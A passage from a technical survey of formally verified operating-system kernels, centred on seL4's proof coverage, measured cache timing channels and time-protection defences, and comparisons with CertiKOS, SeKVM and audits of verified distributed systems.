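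| 32-bit Arm with floating point, or in hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No | Started |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | Executable specification only | No | No | No | No |
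| One kernel shared by several cores | No | No | No | No | No |
| Multikernel | In progress | No | No | No | No |

Trustworthy Systems is the source of the "yes" for RISC-V machine code; the Foundation's page of configurations lists that property only for the Sabre Lite. On RISC-V and Intel, the C proof also does not cover the fast path, an optimized routine for common messages. All these proofs depend on build settings, and most changes to a verified configuration break them, though the number of partitions and their schedule can vary. According to seL4's *Development Roadmap*, verification support now extends to all Arm platforms, and the developers aim to finish automating the work for new platforms in 2027.

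The mixed-criticality version of seL4 is for machines where critical and less critical programs share a processor, as in a car. It controls access to processor time in a principled way, as the ordinary kernel does for memory. This required wide-ranging changes to the code and the system calls. On June 29, 2026, Proofcraft announced that it had proved functional correctness for this version on RISC-V. Proofcraft will now port the proof to 64-bit Arm. This proof does not extend the integrity and confidentiality theorems to the new version.

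Multicore processors pose a more basic problem, because the proofs apply only to a single core. With several cores, one core could withdraw a capability after another has checked it but before that core uses it. The multicore kernel prevents this with a lock that admits one core at a time. But nobody has verified this kernel, it does not support partition scheduling, and its developers do not expect it to satisfy noninterference.

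The developers now favor a multikernel as the next step for verification. Each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own part of memory, so the copies need no lock, and each runs much like the single-core kernel that the proofs describe. Programs on different cores can communicate through shared pages that the kernels manage but never read or write. Avoiding the lock could also improve performance, since Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reported that it can add about 50% overhead to critical kernel operations.

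The multikernel design also assumes that each copy of the kernel is set up correctly, because every copy runs in kernel mode with access to the whole machine and nothing else prevents one from overwriting another. Builders currently give each copy a separate description of its hardware, and the developers plan to reduce the chance of setup mistakes, for example in sharing the interrupt controller. According to the roadmap, the multikernel verification project is due to end in the third quarter of 2028.

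### The value of a short list

The seL4 developers say that assumptions are "not limitations or problems". The proofs let someone who wants to trust the kernel concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of examining thousands of lines of code, any of which may contain an error. Klein made the same case in 2009, writing that the proof removes 7,500 lines of C from what has to be examined. In the Foundation's defect record, every functional defect reported since 2009 lay outside the verified code, which supports his argument.

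The record also supports the view that attacks shift to whatever the proofs assume. Klein told attackers that they would have to look at the assumptions. An attacker who wants to control an seL4 machine has no reason to study the C code if a DMA driver offers a way around it. Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which customers discover after the disaster. In February 2018 Google reported more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free". The count is crude, since some of those pages may have denied such claims, but it suggests that many readers never reach the list of assumptions. Users must also accept the restrictions that the proofs impose, such as drivers that must poll, whether or not the assumptions hold on their machines.

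Both views are right about the assembly and boot code, where a short list of assumptions clearly helps. A reviewer can read 340 lines, and an attacker looking for errors there has only those lines to search. The DMA assumption is also specific, since a builder can find out which devices in a machine use DMA.

The hardware assumption is harder to check because nobody can list everything it covers. The developers call their list of assumptions exhaustive, and in a sense it was complete even when Lyons found the uncleared mark, because it already included the assumption that hardware matches the model. But no one could have learned from that assumption which piece of state was missing. Better processor models help, but they have limits. Arm's reference manual calls the results of some instructions "UNPREDICTABLE" or "UNKNOWN", which leaves chip designers free to choose. The instruction-set model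 treats an unknown value as fixed, although on a real chip it can change over time. Murray and van Oorschot compared about 7,000 lines of formal definitions with the manual's wording and concluded that this difference is unlikely to matter for isolation.

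## Timing channels: measurements and attempts at proof

The 2013 confidentiality theorem does not model time, so programs on seL4 can still pass secrets through how long operations take. Murray and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that, on ordinary hardware, system builders can narrow such channels but not remove them. Researchers, including some from the same group, have since measured the channels, built defences into experimental versions of the kernel, and begun trying to prove that the defences work.

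### How a shared cache carries a secret

A cache is a small, fast memory where the processor keeps copies of recently used data in lines, which are blocks of 32 or 64 bytes on the processors discussed here. When a program loads new data into a full part of the cache, the processor evicts an existing line to make room. This affects the speed of a computation but not its result.

Suppose the payroll and weather programs take turns on one processor and share no memory. The cache has 1,024 lines. Reading a line takes 10 cycles from the cache and 100 from main memory. The weather program fills the cache with its own data. During the next turn, code planted in the payroll program evicts 0, 256, 512 or 768 of those lines by reading that many lines of its own memory. The weather program then rereads its data and measures how long this takes, which is 10,240, 33,280, 56,320 or 79,360 cycles. The four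 possible times encode two bits per round. At 333 rounds a second, the channel carries about 667 bits per second and can leak a 256-bit key in under 0.4 seconds.

Both programs used only memory for which they held capabilities. The kernel's formal model has no cache, so the four situations are identical in the model.

Real measurements are noisy, so researchers use Shannon's definition of capacity. Write P(o|i) for the probability that the receiver observes o when the sender chooses i. The capacity in bits per observation is

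C = max Σ p(i) · P(o|i) · log₂( P(o|i) / P(o) ),

where the sum runs over all i and o, P(o) is the overall probability of observing o, and the maximum is over all ways p of choosing inputs. Multiplying C by the number of observations per second gives the bandwidth. If the payroll program used only two settings and the weather program misread 11% of the rounds, the capacity would fall from 1 bit to about 0.5. With a suitable error-correcting code, the two programs could still send long messages almost without error, at nearly half the original speed.

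Adding random noise is a poor defence against timing channels. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) calculated in *The Last Mile* that reducing a channel's capacity by more than a factor of ten this way takes enough noise to severely slow the whole system. They studied defences that weaken the signal instead.

### Six processors running seL4

Cock and colleagues collected about 2,000 hours of observations over 12 months. In their main experiment, a sender and a receiver shared one core. The sender evicted a chosen number of cache lines, and the receiver then touched as many lines of its own memory as it could before its turn ended, while a helper thread kept count. The receiver's only clock was the regular end of its turn, set by the kernel's scheduler. On the Exynos4412, a Samsung phone chip from 2012, each observation carried about 7 bits, for a rate of roughly 2,400 bits per second.

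One of the two defences tried, instruction-based scheduling, ends a turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. A receiver slowed by cache evictions then gets a longer turn and touches the same number of cache lines. This required changing only 18 lines of kernel code on Arm, but it works only if the receiver has no other clock, such as a network connection.

Cache colouring divides the cache between partitions. The address of a block of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, and the kernel chooses which pages of memory each partition gets. These parts are called colours. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where w is the number of places that can hold a given block and P is the page size. The Exynos4412 has a 1 MiB second-level cache, 16 places per block and 4 KiB pages, so it has 16 colours. If the payroll program gets pages of eight colours and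 the weather program gets pages of the other eight, neither can evict the other's data from that cache.

In any finite sample, a channel that carries no information appears to carry a little. Cock and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 such channels and recorded the largest bandwidth that appeared by chance. A measured value above this maximum is strong evidence of a leak, but a value below it does not rule one out. The table gives bandwidths in bits per second, with the chance maximum in parentheses.

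| Processor | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.MX31 (Arm, 2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 (0.02) | 7.1 (3.8) |
| E6550 (Intel, 2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 (11) | 76 (42) |
| DM3730 (Arm, 2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 (0.26) | 1.7 (0.9) |
| AM3358 (Arm, 2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 (0.32) | 5.0 (2.7) |
| i.MX6 (Arm, 2011) | 2,100 | Not tested | 12 (6.3) |
| Exynos4412 (Arm, 2012) | 2,400 | 400 (1.2) | 27 (15) |

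The Sabre Lite board, which uses the i.MX6 chip, has the fullest set of seL4 proofs. Without a defence against timing channels, two partitions on that chip could communicate at 2,100 bits per second in violation of the policy, even though every theorem still held.

Cache colouring left a detectable channel on all six processors, and both defences were less effective on the more complex ones. Instruction-based scheduling failed on the Exynos4412 because the processor delivered the interrupt that ends a turn slightly late, by a delay that depended on the number of cache misses. Some of the leak that remained after colouring came from the TLB, which stores page-table entries and which colouring does not divide. Clearing the TLB at each switch reduced the leak on the Exynos4412 only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the rest. At 25 bits per second,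 a 1,024-bit encryption key leaks in about 41 seconds.

These figures also depend on what the receiver measures. On the AM3358 with colouring, counting lines gave 5 bits per second, while recording the processor's cycle counter in the helper thread gave 2,900. A shift of a few cycles in when a turn ended decided whether the helper's loop stopped at once or ran for another whole turn, which made a tiny signal easy to read. The counter also skipped a cycle when the processor mispredicted a branch, which produced a new channel of 1,100 bits per second. A kernel can close this channel by giving each partition a virtual counter. The bandwidths in the table are therefore the best that particular receivers achieved, and a better-designed receiver might achieve more.

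Timing channels can also work across a network. Cock and colleagues reproduced Lucky 13, an attack that uses the time a server takes to reject altered encrypted messages to learn about their contents. The encryption library OpenSSL still leaked on Arm after a "constant-time" repair. It worked better to have the operating system hold each reply until a fixed delay had passed, which added about 10 microseconds instead of 60.

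### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that use the cache channel to leak data that a program has no right to read. Both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions before it knows whether they should run. If they should not, the processor discards their results but does not undo their effects on the cache.

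In Meltdown, a program tries to read a byte of kernel memory. The page table forbids this, and the processor eventually stops the program with a fault, but many chips first pass the byte to the instructions that follow. Those instructions use its value to choose which of 256 lines in the attacker's own memory to load. The processor discards the byte, but the attacker then times a load from each line, and the fast one reveals the byte's value.

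Spectre leaves the page tables' protection intact. The attacker trains the processor's branch predictor, which guesses the path a program will take, so that the victim's code briefly runs down a wrong path. There it reads a secret that it is allowed to read, and leaves a trace in the cache.

Meltdown more directly violates the assumption that hardware matches its model. In the seL4 model, a forbidden read causes a fault and has no other effect. On an affected chip, the hardware checked the read but released the data anyway, so the claim that no path avoids the check was false for reading. The theorems remained true of the model, and further work on the kernel's C code would not have revealed the problem. Neither attack lets a program write to forbidden memory, so the integrity theorem's conclusion held up better than the confidentiality theorem's.

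Spectre also weakened a common reason for ignoring covert channels, that they require a willing sender inside the victim. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) points out that Spectre makes honest code act as the sender.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argued that an operating system should keep partitions apart in time as a matter of course, just as it keeps their memory apart. They built this into an experimental seL4 and published the final version of their results in 2019. Their design has five parts:

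- **Dividing caches.** The kernel colours the larger caches, including those that several cores share.
- **Flushing.** At each switch between partitions, the kernel clears the state inside the core that it cannot colour: the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor.
- **One kernel per partition.** A new system call copies the kernel's code, stack and almost all its global data into memory of the partition's own colours.
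- **Careful sharing.** The copies still share a few items, such as the scheduler's queues. At each switch between partitions, just before the padding described below, the kernel loads these items into the cache, so that the time to read them afterwards does not depend on what ran before.
- **Padding and interrupts.** The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition, and it delivers a partition's device interrupts only during that partition's turns.

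The kernel copies turned out to be necessary. On an Intel processor with coloured user memory but a single shared kernel, a sender could signal through its choice of system call, because each call loaded different kernel code into the cache. The receiver learned 0.79 bits in each two-millisecond round, or 395 bits per second. With separate kernel copies, the measured leak fell to 0.0006 bits per round, which the researchers' tool could not distinguish from zero.

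Padding matters because flushing takes longer when the cache contains more modified data to write back to memory. On an Arm board, the sender could signal 1.4 bits per switch through this delay alone. The treatment of interrupts also relaxes a restriction of the confidentiality theorem, which requires builders to turn off device interrupts.

Ge and colleagues measured leakage through each hardware component of an Intel Haswell processor and the i.MX6, in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per observation. They randomly shuffled the receiver's observations 100 times to calculate how large a leak could appear by chance. The table shows this limit in parentheses.

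| Component | Intel, no defence | Intel, time protection | Arm, no defence | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
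| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The second-level cache on the Intel processor is the clear exception. The researchers traced most of this leak to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and loads it early. The prefetcher keeps a record of past accesses, and Intel offered no instruction to clear that record alone. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the 4.1 millibits that chance could explain. The researchers could close the channel by turning the prefetcher off and flushing every cache at each switch, but that took 271 microseconds, compared with 30 for their own method.

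Some of the Arm results are weaker than they look. After padding, one measurement of the leak through the switching delay was 210 millibits, below the limit of 237 expected from chance. This is consistent with no leak, but the experiment could not have detected a leak of 100 millibits per switch.

The defence used little processor time. On both processors, the work at each switch took about 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, not counting padding. With half the cache and full padding, a standard set of scientific programs ran 3.4% slower on average on Intel and 1.1% slower on Arm, although the worst case on Intel was 11%. Messages between programs took about 14% more cycles on the Arm board, because the processor could no longer use one set of memory mappings for a single kernel.

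Ge and colleagues left out covert channels between programs running at the same time on different cores. Such programs share the memory bus, and one can signal to another by varying how much bandwidth it uses. No available hardware could divide the bus strictly enough to prevent this, so their confinement scenario requires that only one partition run at a time, even on a multicore chip. They protected against a spy on another core watching an honest victim. Such a spy recovered the pattern of a GnuPG decryption key from the shared cache without colouring, but detected nothing with it.

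Time protection would block a Spectre attack across partitions, because the trace in the cache could not reach the attacker. It would not block Meltdown, in which the attacker both leaves and reads the trace within a single partition. An operating system can defend against Meltdown by removing most kernel memory from a running program's address space, but only a change to the processor removes the flaw.

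### An instruction to clear hidden state

The Intel prefetcher illustrates that a kernel can clear only the state that the processor provides a way to clear. Manufacturers guarantee that instructions will compute the right results, but usually guarantee nothing about what affects their speed. Ge and colleagues had to clear Intel's first-level instruction cache by jumping through a buffer of the same size, a method that relied on guesses about undocumented behaviour. They called for a new contract between hardware and software that would let an operating system divide or flush every shared resource.

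RISC-V made it possible to test the idea, because anyone may design a processor for it and add instructions. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposed a temporal fence instruction, fence.t, that makes the timing of later instructions independent of earlier ones. It clears only state inside the core, since the operating system can partition the caches outside it by colouring. The instruction accepts a list of components to clear, so the researchers could test each channel separately.

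In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff and colleagues compared their fence.t instruction with a defence written entirely in software. The software defence left some channels open and slowed the system greatly. The fence.t instruction resets the vulnerable state inside the core and pads the switch so that it takes the same time whatever ran before.

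Those processors were simple and executed instructions in order. Fast modern processors reorder instructions and keep far more hidden state. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) extended the method to the OpenC910, an out-of-order RISC-V core, by having software do part of the clearing with mechanisms the core already had. They reported full protection against timing channels for that core, with a performance overhead of 1.0% and negligible extra hardware.

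A RISC-V task group is considering the instruction for the official standard, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*. Until a standard requires the instruction, only processors whose designers choose to include it will have it. PlanV, a company in Munich, plans to formally verify the hardware implementation.

### Proving timing safe without modelling time

A direct proof about timing would need a model of how long every instruction takes, which nobody outside the manufacturer could write for most modern processors. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) proposes instead using a highly simplified model of the hardware that programs share to prove that whatever determines timing is independent of other partitions' secrets. Such a proof would be about state rather than time, and the seL4 proofs already handle state.

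A simplified version of the argument shows how. Let f be the hidden state that the kernel can flush, and let c be the part of the coloured caches that belongs to the weather program. Let m be everything else that the weather program can see. Assume that its next step takes T(m, f, c) cycles, where T is some fixed function that nobody needs to know. Now compare two runs that differ only in the payroll program's secret, under a policy of total isolation. When the weather program's turn begins:

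1. f is the same in both runs, because the kernel has just reset it to a fixed value.
2. c is the same, because neither the payroll program nor its copy of the kernel can touch cache lines of the weather program's colours.
3. m is the same, by the kind of confidentiality theorem that seL4 already has.
4. The clock shows the same time, because the kernel waited until a fixed moment before switching.

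Every input to T is the same in both runs, so the weather program's first step takes the same time and leaves the same state. By induction, the same is true of every later step of the turn. The program's timing measurements therefore reveal nothing about the secret.

The argument fails if the processor has hidden state outside f and c, if a flush leaves state behind, or if the padding is too short for the slowest possible switch. It also fails if the kernel accesses a wrong address while serving a partition. Functional correctness does not rule this out, because a kernel can read an unnecessary address, leave a trace in the cache and still return the correct result.

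*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) formalised these defences and the hardware features they rely on, in a form that can connect to seL4's information-flow proofs. The result assumes that the kernel touches only permitted addresses, which still has to be proved for seL4. A companion paper (Sison et al., 2023) defined the security property. This property allows a policy to specify which hidden state may carry information and when, whereas the policies in the original seL4 proofs allow one partition to affect either all of another's state or none of it.

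The work then stopped when its Australian Research Council grant ran out. It restarted with funding that Germany's Cyberagentur announced in January 2025. According to Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the September seL4 summit, the group had intended to record every address the kernel touched in the abstract specification, prove that these all belonged to the current partition, and carry the result down to the C code by refinement.

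Refinement did not carry the property down to the C code, because the code touches addresses that the specification never mentions. For example, the abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread, but the C code has to read a queue in memory to find one. Many existing proofs also rely on certain kernel operations leaving the state unchanged, and recording an address changes that state. Even after some repairs, the group counted more than 685 places where proofs broke, and gave up on the approach.

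The replacement fixes in advance the set of addresses that a partition may touch. The group aims to prove, as an invariant, that references between kernel objects never point outside this set. It then aims to show that checks added to the formal version of the C code always pass. Two honours students developed parts of the method in theses completed in 2025. In September 2026 the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, and no theorem yet covered timing for seL4's C code.

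These proofs concern total isolation, but useful systems need communication. In the temperature example, the recorder writes a page that the display reads, and the policy forbids any flow back. But the display's reads can push lines of the shared page out of the cache or bring them in, and the recorder can detect this by timing its own accesses, so information can still flow from the display to the recorder.

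Sison reported that Varun Sethu, a student in the group, had tested three remedies. Copying the data between separate buffers at each switch removed the leak but added 19% to 34% overhead per page. Reserving cache colours for shared pages wasted space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours. Loading other data over the shared lines to clear them still left a leak for larger buffers, because the cache seemed to evict lines at random. The group is now trying a RISC-V platform whose last-level cache can flush one partition's share without flushing the rest.

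### Narrowing channels and removing them

The measurements support the 2013 judgment, which was about processors that builders could buy. In 2014 every tested processor still leaked despite cache colouring, and in 2019 the Intel processor still leaked despite all of Ge and colleagues' defences. Trustworthy Systems concludes from its own investigations that complete time protection is impossible on current hardware.

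Whether a narrower channel is safe enough depends on the size of the secret. At the Exynos4412's original 2,400 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key leaks in under half a second, and colouring and flushing extend that to about 40 seconds. The delay hardly matters to an attacker whose code runs for months. A one-gigabyte database, however, would take about 39 days to leak at the original rate and about 10 years at the reduced one.

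The later programme is consistent with the 2013 judgment because it relies on changing the hardware. Its experiments on RISC-V make it plausible that a processor can provide what the proof needs with little overhead. But a measurement covers only the attacks someone tried, and the cycle counter on the AM3358 shows how easily an experimenter can miss a large channel. Even a finished proof would hold only for hidden state as the model divides it, into a part that is flushed and a part that is split between partitions.

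An open processor design makes that division easier to check. An engineer with the source of a RISC-V core can list every storage element in it and try to prove that fence.t resets each one, which nobody outside Intel could do for the Haswell prefetcher. The chip could still differ from its source, and the memory bus would remain a timing channel whenever partitions run at the same time on different cores. A builder who needs to protect a short key on an ordinary processor today should therefore keep untrusted code off that machine.

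## Other verified kernels, and how verified systems fare under audit and attack

Most of the evidence so far concerns one kernel, seL4, and much of it comes from the people who built it. Other teams have proved comparable theorems about other systems with other tools. Outsiders have also read the code of verified systems, run random tests on them and attacked them, which can expose faults that the proofs don't cover.

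### Verified kernels before and after seL4

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) calls Kit the first kernel whose program anyone verified directly. Kit was about 300 lines of machine language for an imaginary computer, and its proof showed, among other things, that its tasks were independent of one another. It was too small to show that a useful kernel could have such a proof.

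INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel that Green Hills Software sells for aircraft and military systems. In 2008 it received a Common Criteria certificate at a level that requires formal methods. *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Raymond Richards, 2010) describes the formal analysis. The analysts modeled the kernel in the theorem prover ACL2 and proved that the effect of a step on a piece of memory depends only on data the policy allows to flow there. People then compared the model with the C code by hand. This comparison could miss defects like the 144 that the seL4 proof found in C code.

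CertiKOS, from Yale, has proofs that cover assembly code, which the seL4 proofs assume to be correct. Costanzo, Shao and Gu proved confidentiality for a version called mCertiKOS in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (2016), using the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. They proved unwinding conditions for each system call and used a general framework to carry the result down to the code. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) describes a multicore CertiKOS whose fine-grained locks let several processors work inside the kernel at once. The proof covers correctness, but not secrecy between virtual machines.

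Nickel, a 2018 framework by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues at the University of Washington, automates much of the verification. A developer writes the information-flow policy in Python, and Nickel uses the Z3 solver to check both the kernel's interface and its implementation against that policy. If a check fails, the developer gets a counterexample. For a pool of 10 memory blocks shared by two programs, it could be a pair of states that look the same to one program, although its next request for a block succeeds in one state and fails in the other. This approach limits the kernel's design, because each system call must finish within a fixed number of steps for the solver to consider every case.

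| System | Property proved | Subject of the proof | Tool | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B (certified 2008) | Separation of partitions | Model, compared with C code by hand | ACL2 | One |
| seL4 (2009–2013) | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality | C code, and machine code on some processors | Isabelle/HOL and solvers | One |
| mCertiKOS (2016) | Confidentiality | C and assembly code | Coq | One |
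| Kernels built with Nickel (2018) | Noninterference | Interface specification and implementation | Z3 | One |
| SeKVM (2021) | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | C and assembly code of a small core | Coq | Several |
| ARINC 653 multicore messaging (2025) | Intransitive noninterference | Model of the messaging mechanism | Isabelle/HOL | Several |

The last row is Sun and colleagues' work on security-preserving refinement. Another paper, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), covers AMD's technology for encrypting a virtual machine's memory so that the software managing the machine cannot read it. The paper defines confidentiality, integrity and availability for such machines, and reports machine-checked proofs of the first two for AMD's platform.

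Different teams using different provers have therefore reached similar results, so seL4's are unlikely to depend on a quirk of Isabelle or the skill of one group. But most of these systems are small and were designed for verification from the start. Barthe lists further examples, including a simple separation kernel for 32-bit Arm whose developers proved it equivalent to an ideal model that is secure by construction. Attempts on large commercial software have covered less. According to *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), one project verified about 20% of Microsoft's Hyper-V and proved no security property of the whole.

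### A small core that confines Linux

Li and colleagues wanted a proof about software that people already use. A hypervisor is a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own operating system. KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, has more than two million lines of code together with the kernel it belongs to, far too many to verify. Li and colleagues divided it into two parts and called the result SeKVM:

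- KCore, the small core, has 3,800 lines, of which 400 are assembly. It also uses a separately verified cryptographic library of about 10,000 lines. KCore runs in the Arm processor's hypervisor mode, which has more privilege than the mode for ordinary kernels.
- KServ contains everything else, including the Linux kernel with its drivers. It runs at a lower privilege level, and the proof allows it to do anything that the hardware and KCore permit.

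KCore controls a second set of page tables that limits the memory each virtual machine and KServ can reach. It also records the owner of every page. Suppose a virtual machine holding payroll data touches an address that has no memory behind it yet:

1. The hardware stops the machine and passes control to KCore, which saves the contents of the machine's registers in its own memory.
2. KCore hands control to KServ, which chooses a free page. KServ does the complicated work of managing memory, but it can only propose a page.
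3. KCore checks that no other virtual machine owns the page, and that no device belonging to KServ or another machine can reach it.
4. KCore removes the page from KServ's table, adds it to the payroll machine's table and restarts the machine.

When the payroll machine later releases the page, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can reuse it. KCore also controls the IOMMU, which seL4's verified configurations leave out. SeKVM's theorem therefore covers attacks through DMA devices, provided the IOMMU works as modeled.

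The theorem is a form of noninterference. Write V(σ, p) for the part of the state σ that belongs to party p, which may be a virtual machine or KServ. Two states σ₁ and σ₂ look the same to p when

V(σ₁, p) = V(σ₂, p).

If the payroll machine writes a salary of 40,000 to its page in one run and 50,000 in another, KServ's part of the state is the same in both. Li and colleagues proved that if two states look the same to a party, no step by any party will let it tell them apart. KServ and the other machines therefore cannot learn the salary. The same theorem gives integrity, because KServ and the other machines cannot change the payroll machine's private data.

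A machine also has to send data through KServ, which holds the network drivers. The machine encrypts the salary and puts the result in a page it shares with KServ. The encrypted text differs between the two runs, so strict noninterference fails even though the text reveals nothing useful to KServ. The proof therefore replaces whatever KServ reads from a shared page with an arbitrary value that depends only on KServ's own state. Li and colleagues call the function that supplies this value a data oracle.

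This makes each virtual machine its own declassifier, like the mail filter. If the payroll program shares the salary unencrypted or uses weak encryption, the salary leaks even though KCore has worked correctly. Li and colleagues therefore assume that virtual machines do not reveal their own data and that they encrypt whatever they send through KServ. They also exclude side channels and trust the compiler, because no verified compiler existed for multiprocessor Arm code. The theorem does not guarantee that a virtual machine will run, since KServ decides when each one gets a processor.

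The confinement has little effect on speed. On an eight-core Arm server, most of the application benchmarks ran less than 10% slower than on bare hardware, much as they did with unmodified KVM. The worst case was sending bulk data over the network, where the virtual machine had to call KCore to share each packet. SeKVM works with standard Linux drivers and unmodified guest operating systems, so it meets the requirement of usefulness better than a kernel that runs a few special programs.

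### Errors found by proving more

Li and colleagues found most of their bugs while proving noninterference. A proof that the code follows its specification would not have revealed these bugs, because the specification itself was insecure. Some of the bugs were in a version that the group had already used in a 2019 paper. They are good examples of mediation that looks complete:

- Linux can allocate memory in blocks of 2 MB, each made of 512 ordinary pages. KCore checked who owned the first page and accepted the other 511 unchecked, so KServ could keep access to a machine's memory.
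- One processor could check that a page had no owner just before another processor gave that page to a virtual machine. The first would then add the page to KServ's table, and both parties could use it. The check was correct when KCore made it and out of date when KCore relied on it. The fix was to hold a lock until the table was complete.
- If two virtual processors of one machine touched the same empty address, KCore filled in the table entry twice. A hostile KServ could supply a different page the second time and so replace data that the machine had already written.
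- Two further bugs concerned devices. KCore did not properly track pages that several of KServ's devices could reach, and it did not stop KServ from changing a device's table after a virtual machine had started.

Refinement is also harder with several processors. Suppose KCore needs to give a virtual machine page 7 but first enters in the page table page 8, which belongs to another machine, and then corrects the entry. The final table is right, and a lock keeps other kernel code out. But the lock doesn't stop the memory hardware from reading the table, so a program on another processor can read page 8 before the correction. Ordinary refinement compares the table before and after the operation, so it accepts this code. Li and colleagues required a proof to account for every value the hardware could read. The faulty code exposes three successive values of the entry, where the specification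 allows two, so the proof fails.

Their hardware model still assumed that all processors see memory operations in one common order, but Arm processors reorder operations to save time. *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware*, by Tao, Yao and colleagues (October 2021), gives examples of code that is provably correct in the simple model but fails on such processors.

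In one example, each new virtual machine gets the next unused identity number, which is protected by a lock that works like the ticket counter in a shop. Processor 1 holds ticket 4, processor 2 holds ticket 5, and the counter shows 4, so processor 2 should wait. But an Arm processor may predict that its wait is over and read the next identity number early. Processor 1 reads the same number, adds one to it and releases the lock. The counter now shows 5, which matches processor 2's prediction, so processor 2 keeps the number it read and two machines have the same identity. Saltzer and Schroeder required a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and the monitor would fail that requirement here although each line of its code was correct in the model.

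In another example, one processor deletes a page-table entry and then clears the copy in the TLB. If the hardware reverses the two steps, another processor can reload the old entry between them and keep reading the page after losing access.

Tao and colleagues identified six conditions under which most of a kernel proof done in the simple model also holds on real Arm hardware. For example, kernel code must use locks with suitable memory barriers, which are instructions that limit reordering. They then proved that SeKVM meets these conditions, without changing its code or its earlier proofs. They also pointed out that programmers often justify the simple model by showing that their code has no unprotected simultaneous accesses, but that this argument is circular if they showed it only in the simple model.

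Reviewers checked the published code and proofs, and sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary* lists a "Results Reproduced" badge for the work. This makes a mistake in running the proofs unlikely, but rerunning a proof does not check that its hardware model matches the chip. In a companion paper, Li, Li and colleagues addressed part of that problem by verifying SeKVM's lowest layers against a more detailed model of multiprocessor memory hardware. Their model includes the TLB, which the seL4 proofs do not model.

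### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

The best-known audit of verified software is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to agree on data even when messages get lost and machines crash. The developers of all three systems had proved that their protocols were correct and that the code implemented them.

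Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and tested it, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results to clients. They lay in three places:

| Location | Bugs | Nature of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | The code or its surroundings behaved differently from the proof's assumptions |
| Specification | 3 | The theorem promised less than users would expect, or the wrong thing |
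| Verification tools | 2 | The tools could report success for a program they had not verified |

The first group is the most relevant to a reference monitor. A verified program handles messages as mathematical objects, but a network carries bytes, so some code has to translate between the two. In Verdi, an error in that translation let a client insert extra commands into a request. Chapar's proof assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, but the actual network could, and a repeated message led to inconsistent data. The theorems remained true, but the verified code sometimes received inputs that they did not cover.

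The tool errors are more alarming in principle, since they could make any proof worthless. One caused a prover crash to count as a successful check. Isabelle's small core makes seL4 less exposed to this kind of error, except in its binary verification.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in any of the three systems, although mistakes in such protocols are common and hard to find by testing. This is the audit's main evidence for verification, but it is limited because the auditors could report only the bugs they recognized, and three research prototypes are a small sample. All 16 bugs they found were in the trusted computing base, most of them near the boundary between verified and unverified code. The team therefore built a testing tool for that boundary, which detected 13 of the 16 automatically.

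The systems were not kernels, and one should not expect the same proportions in seL4, because most of its interface is with hardware rather than an operating system. But errors in the assumptions appeared in seL4 too, when Anna Lyons found processor state that the kernel did not clear.

### Random programs and a verified compiler

A compiler is easier to test automatically, because different compilers should turn the same source code into programs that give the same answer. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr used this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, avoiding constructs whose meaning the C standard leaves open. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables, and the researchers compile it with several compilers and compare the numbers. If four compiled versions print 17 and one prints 23, at least one compiler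 has made an error, most likely the one that disagrees.

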